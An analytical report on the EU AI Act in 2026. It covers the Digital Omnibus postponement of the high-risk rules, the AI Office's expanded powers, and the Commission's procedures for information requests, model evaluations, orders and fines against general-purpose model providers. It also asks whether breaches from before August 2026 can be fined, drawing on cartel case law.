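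The Commission also proposed delaying one transparency duty by six months for existing systems. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 would have had until 2 February 2027 to comply.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That reasoning is hard to accept for a proposal that could postpone the Act's main protections for people by up to 16 months. A fixed date was an obvious alternative to the trigger, and the Council adopted it in its drafts within three months.

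The Commission estimated that the changes to the AI Act would save between €297 million and €433 million. The German AI Association (2026) cited projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, a figure that must cover more than these changes.

### From a trigger to fixed dates

The Council's presidency removed the trigger early in the negotiations. The *Second Presidency compromise text* (Council of the European Union, 2026), dated 12 February, made the Commission's latest possible dates the fixed dates. The *Third Presidency compromise text* (Council of the European Union, 2026), dated 5 March, kept those dates. Both drafts also kept February 2027 as the date for marking.

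The German AI Association, which broadly welcomed the Omnibus, also objected to the trigger. It said on 13 March that companies could not plan around a date that depended on a future Commission decision. Fixed dates solved that problem, but they also mean that the high-risk rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing. The legislators did tell the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time.

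Parliament's main additions were about other matters. It wanted national authorities to consider how their enforcement affected competitiveness and innovation, and it proposed a ban on systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The final regulation omits the enforcement clause but includes the ban, along with one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Like Parliament's version, it exempts providers with adequate safeguards, unless the system is intended to generate such material.

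Negotiating new bans took time, and little was left because the high-risk rules were still due to apply on 2 August 2026. In written comments to the Council of the European Union, Finland warned that adding prohibited practices would push adoption closer to that date, while Ireland supported using the Omnibus for a new ban. The European AI Forum had complained in its *Digital Omnibus EAIF Statement* that the institutions had only about seven months to finish. Companies with high-risk systems had to choose between preparing for rules that might not apply and relying on a delay that was not yet law.

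Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), although other accounts give 7 May. The member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 13 May. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

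### Whether anyone proposed a delay for general-purpose models

At least one lobby paper asked for a delay during the negotiations. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register from about the end of March 2026, recommended pausing the whole Act, expressly including general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. It criticised a delay limited to "the high-risk regime alone". It argued that a pause would leave room for a review focused on competitiveness, and that a single date for all the rules would give companies more certainty.

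By then the duties had applied for almost eight months. A pause would have released companies from duties that others had already paid to meet. It would also have prevented the Commission's enforcement powers from taking effect as planned four months later. The guidance that companies lacked in July 2025 had also been available since that summer.

The Commission's proposal, the Council drafts of February and March and the final regulation contain no delay for general-purpose models. A group of members of Parliament or a single government may have proposed one that failed. Kristersson's public criticism in 2025 shows that at least one head of government had doubts about continuing on schedule.

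### What the final text moved

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaces points (a) and (c) of Article 113 and adds a point (d). Point (a) now sets the start date for the new bans, and point (c) postpones the high-risk rules. Point (d) sets when a group of articles that amend other EU laws begin to apply, including the article that allows collective actions under the Act. The legislators did not change point (b) or the general date of 2 August 2026, so the duties for general-purpose AI models and the powers to enforce them kept their dates.

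The Digital Omnibus also amended Article 111. It replaced paragraph 2, on existing high-risk systems, and added paragraph 4, on marking. It did not change paragraph 3, which gives older general-purpose AI models until August 2027 to comply.

| Rules | Date before the Omnibus | Commission's proposal | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, because of their use | 2 August 2026 | Trigger, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
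| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Trigger, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking by generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of model providers | 2 August 2025 | No change | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's powers and fines for model providers | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |
| Older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 | No change | 2 August 2027 |

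The marking date affects many model developers, but only as providers of chatbots and image generators. Negotiators cut the extra time from six months to four, and systems released on or after 2 August 2026 got none. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, adds that the extra time does not apply to the other transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. A company whose chatbot was released before 2 August 2026 therefore had to disclose this from that date but could wait until December to mark the chatbot's text.

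The delay of the high-risk rules has a lasting effect because it widens the exemption for existing high-risk systems in Article 111(2). The exemption used to cover systems released before 2 August 2026. It now covers systems released before the rules apply, including those released during the delay. The legislators also clarified that releasing one unit before the cutoff is enough to exempt later units of the same system. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

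### Why the high-risk rules moved and the model rules did not

The legislators said they delayed the high-risk rules because standards, other guidance and the national authorities that would supervise the systems were not ready on time. In November 2025 the Commission had also reported delays in designating the bodies that certify some high-risk systems. Without standards, a company has to work out for itself what the law means by, for example, adequate accuracy or human oversight, and it may have to redo that work when the standards arrive.

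The recitals give no separate reason for leaving the model rules unchanged, but the contrast suggests that model providers did not need a delay. They had a finished Code, guidelines and a template, and they did not have to wait for 27 member states to appoint authorities because the AI Office was already supervising them from Brussels.

This explains the 2026 choice better than the 2025 one. Companies were still waiting for all three documents when Regnier refused a pause on 4 July 2025. If missing guidance had been enough to justify a delay, the Commission should have supported one then.

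The contrast in 2026 was also smaller than it looks. Model providers had no harmonised standards either. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, their central supervisor was reportedly understaffed and still had no rules of procedure for fines.

Another likely reason is that the duties for general-purpose models had already begun. The EU could postpone the high-risk rules without releasing anyone from a duty that already applied, but not the rules for general-purpose models. This doesn't explain why the enforcement powers weren't postponed, since they had not yet begun. The legislators could have kept the duties and postponed the fines for another year.

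Who would benefit from a delay probably mattered too. The high-risk rules apply to employers, hospitals, banks, public authorities and many small software companies, while another year without fines for general-purpose models would mainly have helped a few large developers, most of them American. This argument doesn't appear in the recitals, but it fits the rest of the Omnibus, much of which reduces paperwork for smaller companies.

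Treating the two sets of rules differently was reasonable because the high-risk rules lacked the technical detail and the authorities needed to apply them, while model providers had had a year to prepare with most of the guidance available. The length of the high-risk delay is harder to justify, since legislators gave the missing standards as the reason for it but chose dates that do not depend on when the standards are ready.

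### The objections from both sides

Opponents of the delay can point to the people the high-risk rules protect. A job applicant rejected by biased software in early 2027 cannot rely on requirements that would otherwise have applied since August 2026. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but they don't require the same advance testing and documentation. The wider exemption for existing systems strengthens the objection, because a company can release a system during the delay that remains exempt for much longer.

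A delay also rewards companies that did not prepare. The requirements had been public since 2024, although the standards were not ready. A company that built its risk management on time now competes with others that can put off the cost until late 2027.

Many businesses thought the Omnibus did too little. Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the German machinery association, told negotiators that it was the last chance to avert "burdensome double regulation", according to PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. He objected that machinery makers would have to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's existing machine safety law. The legislators largely accepted this objection. They took machinery out of the direct reach of most of the AI Act and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

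The machinery makers had a specific problem (two overlapping laws) and a specific remedy. The case for pausing the model rules was weaker because it rested on general uncertainty. It was strongest in July 2025, when the Code was missing, but even a new company without a safety team already had a year without fines in which to adjust. By 2026, those asking for a pause needed to show which model duties were still impossible to meet, and the lobby paper named none.

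### Codes of practice after the Omnibus

The Omnibus did change the rules for model providers in ways unrelated to dates. Before July 2026, the Commission could approve a code of practice by implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Omnibus removed this power, which the Commission had never used for the general-purpose Code.

Under the new Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the providers' duties and publishes the result. It must take the utmost account of the AI Board's opinion. The legislators reasoned that a formal act was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect. Providers can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The recital that confirms this cites Article 54(2), on EU representatives, but the correct reference is probably Article 55(2), which covers the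 use of codes by providers of models with systemic risk.

Little changes for companies that signed the Code in 2025, since the Commission had already assessed it as adequate without an implementing act. Companies that refused to sign gain slightly more, because they no longer need to worry that "general validity", which the Act did not define exactly, might turn a voluntary document into a standard for everyone. But under the Omnibus, the Commission keeps its separate power to set common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

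### The AI Office's powers over chatbots and other products

In a larger change, the AI Office now has exclusive competence over an AI system if one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model behind it. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the rule as particularly relevant for vertically integrated companies. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

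Suppose an American company runs a chatbot on its own model, and an unrelated Spanish firm builds a recruitment tool on the same model. The AI Office supervises the model and the chatbot. Spanish authorities supervise the recruitment tool, although the AI Office remains responsible for the model inside it.

The rule for companies' own models has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI in products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

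The original Act already let the AI Office supervise systems whose provider had also made the model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus both expands and clarifies its powers. New Articles 75a to 75d allow the Office to:

- enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices, with help from national police if the company resists;
- order a company to give access to its system, explain how it works and preserve data;
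- make a company's commitments legally binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks them;
- impose fines, and daily penalties until the company complies.

Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

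The cap on daily penalties is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, 5% of average daily turnover is €5 million a day. Read literally, the second half of the phrase would allow 5% of annual turnover, or more than €1.8 billion, each day. The legislators are very unlikely to have meant that, and they also required the penalties to be proportionate.

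The Commission originally wanted to define these powers in a later implementing act. The Council's February draft set out many of them in the law itself, and the final text leaves the Commission only practical matters, such as how companies get access to their files. Both Council drafts barred the Office from demanding legally privileged documents. The final articles omit that safeguard, although the Office must still respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

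These powers also matter for the duties on developers' models. The Act gives the Commission no right to inspect premises when it enforces those duties. But Article 75a allows information from an inspection to be used only for "the purpose of this Regulation", which includes the model duties. If officials inspecting a chatbot found evidence that its developer had hidden a serious incident, they could arguably use it in a case about the model. They would still need a genuine reason to inspect the chatbot, because the legislators said the Office may not use one power to avoid the limits on another.

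The Omnibus also affects developers that only supply models. Under the amended Article 25, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. The exemption for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, and it is unclear how a developer could sign agreements with companies that download its weights. The article belongs to the postponed high-risk rules, so it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

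Until then, the AI Office will mainly use its new powers to enforce the bans and the transparency duties. The Commission estimated in 2025 that the additional work, including a test environment for companies, would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could redeploy from elsewhere. Legislators added a requirement to the Act that the Office have adequate resources, but they made this subject to the EU's normal budget procedure and did not guarantee the other 38 posts.

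## The powers that began on 2 August 2026 and the route to a fine

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from a provider, test its model, order changes, take the model off the EU market and impose a fine. The AI Act itself gives the Commission these powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural regulation that the Commission adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed rules on testing and fining.

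### How a case starts

The AI Office can monitor any provider without suspecting a breach, but monitoring does not entitle it to demand anything from the provider. Under Article 89, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, monitoring includes checking whether providers follow approved codes of practice.

Companies that build on a model can complain to the European Commission about its provider. The Commission set out the procedure two days before its powers began, on its page *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Complaints must concern Articles 53 to 55, describe the facts and explain which rules the company thinks the provider broke. They can be in any official EU language but cannot be anonymous. The Commission promises to treat them confidentially, which matters to a company that depends on the supplier it is accusing. It gives no deadline for an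 answer.

The scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. A simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page shows that the panel has 60 members, so 31 must agree. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute; a complaint from a company does not trigger this deadline.

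National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when their own work requires it. For example, an authority may be unable to finish examining a recruitment tool without information about the model inside it.

Other people have no clear right to complain about a model provider. The general form on the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page is for complaints about AI systems, and the Commission tells people not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. This excludes authors, although the public training summary exists largely for them. The Future of Life Institute suggests that an author could complain to a national authority, which would then ask the Commission to act, but it accepts that this reading of the Act is unconfirmed. An author can still write to the AI Office, which may open a case on its own initiative. People who work with a provider have a better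 option in the secure whistleblower tool that the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Requests for information

If informal technical compliance dialogues are not enough, the Office may open a structured dialogue before it demands information, requests access to a model or orders measures, but a provider can't insist on one.

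Article 91 has the lowest threshold of the formal powers, because the Commission can ask for documents and other information about compliance without suspecting a breach. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its tasks.

A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, what the provider must supply, the deadline and the possible fines, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The Act sets no minimum time for the answer. A provider that needs longer can ask for an extension before the deadline, giving reasons. Under the procedural regulation, the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm its investigation.

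A provider's lawyers may answer a request for information on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors. It can be fined for refusing to answer or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer, even if the failure was careless rather than deliberate. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises companies to decide in advance who will handle requests and who will check the answers for accuracy.

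The Commission can now also demand the records behind a provider's compute estimate, which it could not do in the first year.

### Testing a model

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. It also needs one of the two grounds listed on the European Commission's *Article 92* page:

- It wants to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
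- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel.

The Office therefore has to request information under Article 91 before it can run a compliance check. It can start a risk investigation without doing so, and without any sign that the provider has broken a rule.

The Act mentions access through an API and to source code. Under the procedural regulation, the European Commission may also ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. Access can extend to every level the provider gives its own employees.

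These differences affect what testers can learn. Through an ordinary API, they see only the model's answers, often after the provider's filters have removed the dangerous ones. With the weights, they can study the model's internal computation, or train it a little further to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

The Commission must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline in a formal decision. It can set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't nominally comply with a connection too slow for serious testing. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the tests. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and train its model to answer them well.

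The provider's main defence is that the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. It could object, for instance, if the Commission demanded a model's weights only to check whether a chatbot refuses certain questions. It can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but this does not automatically suspend it, and the Commission can fine the provider for refusing access alone.

### Who does the testing

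The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure or directly from the scientific panel. The experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security.

When it assesses an expert's independence, the European Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A strict ban would leave the Commission short of candidates, because people often learn to test the largest models by working for the companies that make them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller than the Office's own staff.

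A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment because of that objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This high standard stops companies from delaying an evaluation with weak objections. It also means that a company with a reasonable but unproven worry about a competitor's former contractor may have to give that person access to its model.

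### Orders to change, restrict or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" measures where necessary and appropriate. The word is misleading, because a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright, training summaries and EU representatives;
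- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The list does not include an order to comply with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can fine a company for skipping its risk assessment, but it can order specific safeguards only after it has evaluated the model and found serious cause for concern.

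Article 93 sets no specific condition for withdrawal, the most drastic measure. Read literally, it would let the Commission take a model off the market over a missing summary of its training content. The requirement that measures be "necessary and appropriate" should prevent that, and a court would very probably find withdrawal disproportionate unless the provider had ignored milder measures.

The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission orders a measure. *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (Springlex, 2024) gives model providers this right by applying an older EU product safety law to them. Under that law's *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), the authority must state its exact grounds and explain how the company can challenge the measure. It must also allow at least ten working days for comments, unless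 the matter is too urgent.

If a provider of a model with systemic risk makes binding commitments in a structured dialogue, the Commission can also end the case by declaring that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. The Commission gets enforceable safeguards without first having to complete an evaluation. Article 93 does not give providers of other models this option.

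Many cases would need only some of these powers. Suppose a software firm complains that the provider of Model B, released in October 2025 in the earlier example, never gave it usable documentation. The Commission could request the documents under Article 91, and if they were adequate, the case might end there. If they didn't exist, the Commission could order the provider to write them, after giving it ten working days to comment. The Commission would have no reason to test the model. If the provider rushed to write the documents and backdated them, the Commission would have a second ground for a fine.

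### Emergency orders

The procedural regulation also lets the European Commission order interim measures before it opens fining proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. It can stop a provider from making a model available without evaluating the model first.

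A provider could challenge this power because Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures. Article 101 requires the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, and a provider could argue that an emergency ban is neither. The Commission could reply that it is only using, in urgent cases, its existing power to restrict a model.

A provider that ignores an emergency order may be hard to punish, because the Act lists fines for disobeying a measure under Article 93 but not for disobeying interim measures. The Commission would be safer basing an emergency order on Article 93 as well. It would then have to show that the restriction was necessary and appropriate, but it could skip the ten working days because of the urgency.

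### From opening proceedings to a decision

The Commission can investigate and order measures before it opens fining proceedings, so a provider may have answered several requests and given access to its model before the Commission formally considers a fine. The Commission can also open proceedings without taking those steps, for example over a missing training summary.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives four grounds for a fine: breaching the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. In each case, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Future of Life Institute argues that the "relevant provisions" probably include procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, as well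 as the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The draft regulation of March 2026 set the minimum at 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late, though it can extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons in time. The procedural regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

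The reply can't exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or very roughly 40,000 words in total. The European Commission also prescribes the format, including the font size and margins. Annexes that only supply evidence don't count toward the limit. Time is likely to be the tighter limit, especially if the provider has to run new tests to answer the Commission's technical claims.

The provider can see the Commission's file only on request and only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for internal documents of the Commission and other authorities. They are not allowed to share what they read with the provider.

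This arrangement protects competitors and customers who gave the Commission sensitive information, but it makes a technical defence harder. If a fine depends on a comparison with a rival's model, the provider's own engineers may be best able to find a mistake, yet they may see only a redacted version. The outside experts have one week to ask for a version they can share with the provider, and the Commission grants these requests only in exceptional cases.

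If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. When a complaint from a company building on the model led to the case, that company can comment first. The Commission can reopen a closed case, for example if:

- the provider breaks its binding commitments, or the measures it took don't work;
- the Commission relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
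- the systemic risks from the model change significantly.

A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it, so a company that appeals a lenient fine risks a larger one.

The procedural regulation sets no target date for a decision, but limitation periods prevent the Commission from waiting indefinitely. Christoph suggests the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months after the Act's main duties took effect for the largest platforms, but none of its early cases under the Act led to a fine in the first year.

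### How large a fine can be

The cap in Article 101 depends on the provider's turnover in the preceding financial year:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × annual worldwide turnover and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount sets the limit.

| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million |
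| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €200 billion | €6 billion | €6 billion |

The formula allows fines that are a larger share of turnover for small companies. The provider with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of its turnover, while the two largest could be fined up to 3%. However, the Commission must set a proportionate fine and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. It must also consider any commitments the provider made in a structured dialogue or under a code of practice.

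The same cap applies to all four grounds. A company with €200 billion in turnover could be fined up to €6 billion for a misleading answer, even if its model met every safety requirement. If the cap for refusing to cooperate were lower, a provider with something serious to hide might find it cheaper to refuse.

Article 101 leaves some uncertainty about whose turnover counts, because it refers to the provider and does not mention a wider corporate group. Christoph's estimate that a maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion is based on the whole group's turnover. A group that develops its models in a separate subsidiary might argue for a much lower maximum.

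The Commission also lacks a convenient tool against a provider that refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set the amount of a penalty, but it lets the Commission impose only fines. By contrast, the Digital Omnibus lets the Commission impose daily penalties in cases about AI systems. If a model provider keeps refusing access after a fine, the Commission may have to start a new case or restrict the model.

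### Eight days without the procedural regulation

The procedural regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 21 July 2026 and entered into force twenty days later, on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. That was eight days after the powers began.

The delay affected only some of the powers. Articles 91 and 93 don't require further rules, so the Commission could request information and order measures from 2 August. Articles 92 and 101 require the Commission to adopt detailed rules for evaluations and fines. If it had demanded access to a model on 5 August, the provider could have objected that these rules were not yet in force. The Act doesn't expressly make the powers depend on those rules, so the Commission might have won, but it would have taken an unnecessary legal risk.

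The eight-day gap seems to have had no practical effect. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, two weeks after the gap closed, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Those requests did not need the procedural regulation. The Commission also could not have fined a provider within eight days while respecting the provider's right to reply.

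An emergency would have been harder to handle because the rule on interim measures was not yet in force, so the Commission would have had to restrict a dangerous model under Article 93 alone. It could have avoided this gap by publishing the regulation by 13 July, or by setting a shorter period between publication and entry into force, as the legislators did with the three days they set for the Digital Omnibus.

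### How prepared the AI Office was

Published staff figures for the AI Office vary mainly because some cover the whole Office and others only its AI safety unit, which oversees the most advanced models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports a parliamentary answer that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in that unit. In late July 2026, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit at 36. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares (2026) that the unit had 38 of the Office's 145 staff (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The differences between 36, 38 and "over 40" probably come from staff changes or different ways of counting.

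The regulation and compliance unit, which also works on enforcement, had another 34 people. The two units therefore had about 70 people, close to the 71 reported in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expected to add about 40 positions across both units during 2027.

By August, the Office had largely set up its complaint channels and procedures, and it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. The scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting. With about 40 people in its safety unit, the Office could send requests to many providers at once, but without outside experts it could probably carry out only a few thorough evaluations of the most advanced models. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose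 models by 2030, which is more than the entire AI Office employed when its powers began.

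## Whether conduct from before August 2026 can be punished

Suppose a provider broke one of its duties in December 2025 and corrected the breach in March 2026. The duty was binding at the time, but Article 101, under which the Commission can fine model providers, did not apply until 2 August 2026. The AI Act does not specify whether the Commission can fine the provider for the earlier breach, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on it. The nearest guidance comes from cartel cases, so any answer is an inference. Those cases suggest that the Commission probably can't fine a breach that ended before that date, but can fine one that continued after it.

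Law firms have mostly written about when fines start, not about when the breach must have happened. Latham & Watkins' *Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung* (2025) says that new models had to comply immediately but that fines would come only from 2 August 2026. Houthoff's *AI Act* gives the same date for penalties, and DLA Piper's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) describes them as postponed until then. These statements leave open whether earlier breaches can be fined. In August 2026 Wilson Sonsini wrote that formal powers now backed the existing duties, but did not say whether this covered breaches from the previous year. Neither did the European Commission when it explained what would change that month.

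### Why the Commission may be able to fine earlier breaches

A fine for a breach before August 2026 would not make past conduct unlawful retroactively, because the duties have applied since August 2025. Article 101 also sets no earliest date for the breach. Providers had notice as well, because the EU published the Act, including the maximum fine, in July 2024, more than a year before the duties began.

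The procedural regulation also supports the view that earlier conduct can be punished. It lets the Commission impose a fine within five years of the conduct, with no exception for conduct before 2 August 2026. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July 2026, when every breach so far had happened in the rules' first year. If it had thought it could not fine those breaches, it could have excluded them.

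But a limitation period can only restrict a power that already exists. The procedural regulation only implements the AI Act, so if the Act rules out fines for the first year, the Commission could not have used the regulation to allow them. The lack of a cut-off shows at most how the Commission reads the Act.

### Why it may not

The legislators deliberately delayed Article 101, according to the January 2024 draft to give providers time to adapt. If the Commission could fine providers for every first-year breach as soon as its powers began, the delay would have postponed the fines without protecting providers while they adapted. The Commission could answer that the legislators promised only a year without fines, and that providers received it.

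The more serious obstacle is Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU institutions and forbids a heavier penalty than the one applicable when the offence took place. Article 101 was already part of EU law in December 2025, but it was not yet applicable, so the maximum fine for a model provider was arguably zero. The Commission is unlikely to avoid Article 49 by arguing that it refers to criminal offences and that AI Act fines are administrative. Competition fines are also administrative, and the Court has tested them against the same principle.

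### What the Court decided in cartel cases

The steel company Thyssen Stahl took part in a cartel from December 1993 to December 1994, in breach of the European Coal and Steel Community Treaty, which expired in July 2002. In December 2006 the Commission fined ThyssenKrupp Nirosta, which had accepted liability for the conduct, about €3.2 million under a newer regulation. The company argued that no law in force still penalised breaches of the old treaty.

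The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *ThyssenKrupp Nirosta* (C-352/09 P). It held that the Commission must have the power to fine when it takes its decision, and that new procedural rules generally apply as soon as they enter into force. But it took the penalty itself from the old treaty, which applied at the time of the cartel. On the same day, the Court upheld a €10 million fine on ArcelorMittal Luxembourg (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the Commission’s decisions fining ArcelorMittal Luxembourg*, 2011).

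Article 101 of the AI Act contains both the Commission's power to fine and the penalty itself. The Commission has had the power since August 2026, which is enough for a decision it takes now. But the penalty did not apply to a breach that ended in March 2026. ThyssenKrupp lost partly because a fine had been possible throughout the cartel, so it "could not be unaware of the consequences of its conduct". A model provider reading the AI Act in 2025 would have seen that it could be fined, but only from August 2026.

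One passage in the judgment favours the Commission if read literally. The Court said that later legal changes do not let companies escape punishment if the treaties had clearly defined the infringements and penalties "before the material time", and the AI Act defined both in 2024. But the Court was discussing a penalty that already applied when the company broke the rules, whereas legislators deliberately delayed the application of the AI Act's penalties.

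The Court also noted that the Commission had warned companies in 2002 that they would not escape punishment when the old treaty expired. For the AI Act, the Commission announced that it would enforce the duties with fines from August 2026, which leaves open how it will treat earlier breaches. It also told signatories of the Code of Practice that it would not reproach them for violating the Act if they were still implementing the Code in good faith. A signatory could argue that it had relied on this assurance.

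*Toshiba* (C-17/10) concerned a cartel in electrical switchgear that ran from 1988 to 2004. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' summary, *CJEU* (2012), the Court held that EU competition rules did not apply to the cartel's effects on Czech territory before the Czech Republic joined the EU on 1 May 2004, even in proceedings that began after that date. The Court explained that substantive rules cover earlier situations only if their wording, aims or general scheme clearly show that they should. Nothing in Article 113 of the AI Act clearly shows that Article 101 should cover earlier conduct.

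The Commission could rightly distinguish *Toshiba* because the EU's ban on cartels had not yet applied on Czech territory, whereas the AI Act's duties did apply in the first year. But the Court treated the penalty in *ThyssenKrupp Nirosta* as substantive law, so the same test should apply to the penalty in Article 101, even though the duties it enforces are older. The Court has not confirmed this combined reading of the two judgments.

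The air cargo cartel resembles the first year of the AI Act more closely. The EU treaty's competition rules already covered airlines, but the regulation containing the Commission's fining power excluded flights between EU airports and third countries until 1 May 2004, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment on Lufthansa. On those routes, the Commission counted the infringement only from that date, although it dated the cartel within Europe from 1999. This suggests that the Commission would be cautious about first-year breaches of the AI Act, but it doesn't prove that a court would have stopped the Commission from going further back, because the Commission chose the date itself.

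### Three breaches by Model B's provider

Model B, from the earlier example, was released in the EU on 15 October 2025. Suppose its provider has still not published a training summary on 15 September 2026. The provider might argue that it broke the duty only once, on release day, before Article 101 applied. That argument would probably fail, because the provider owes the summary until it publishes one. The Commission could therefore fine it for at least the period since 2 August 2026.

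They could still disagree about the amount of the fine. The Commission must consider how long an infringement lasted, and this one has lasted eleven months, but only about six weeks since Article 101 began to apply. *Toshiba* supports counting only the six weeks, because the Court divided a continuing cartel at the date when the EU rules began to apply. The earlier months could still matter as evidence, because a company that was already nine months late when the Commission's powers began could hardly claim that it had overlooked the duty.

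Suppose the provider notified the Commission of Model B's systemic risk in mid-November 2025, three months late, and supplied the last missing details on 2 February 2026. The Commission can probably fine providers for late notification in general, but this breach ended six months before Article 101 applied. Under the reasoning in the cartel cases, the Commission probably cannot fine it. This would also be a risky test case for the Commission, because the provider corrected the breach voluntarily.

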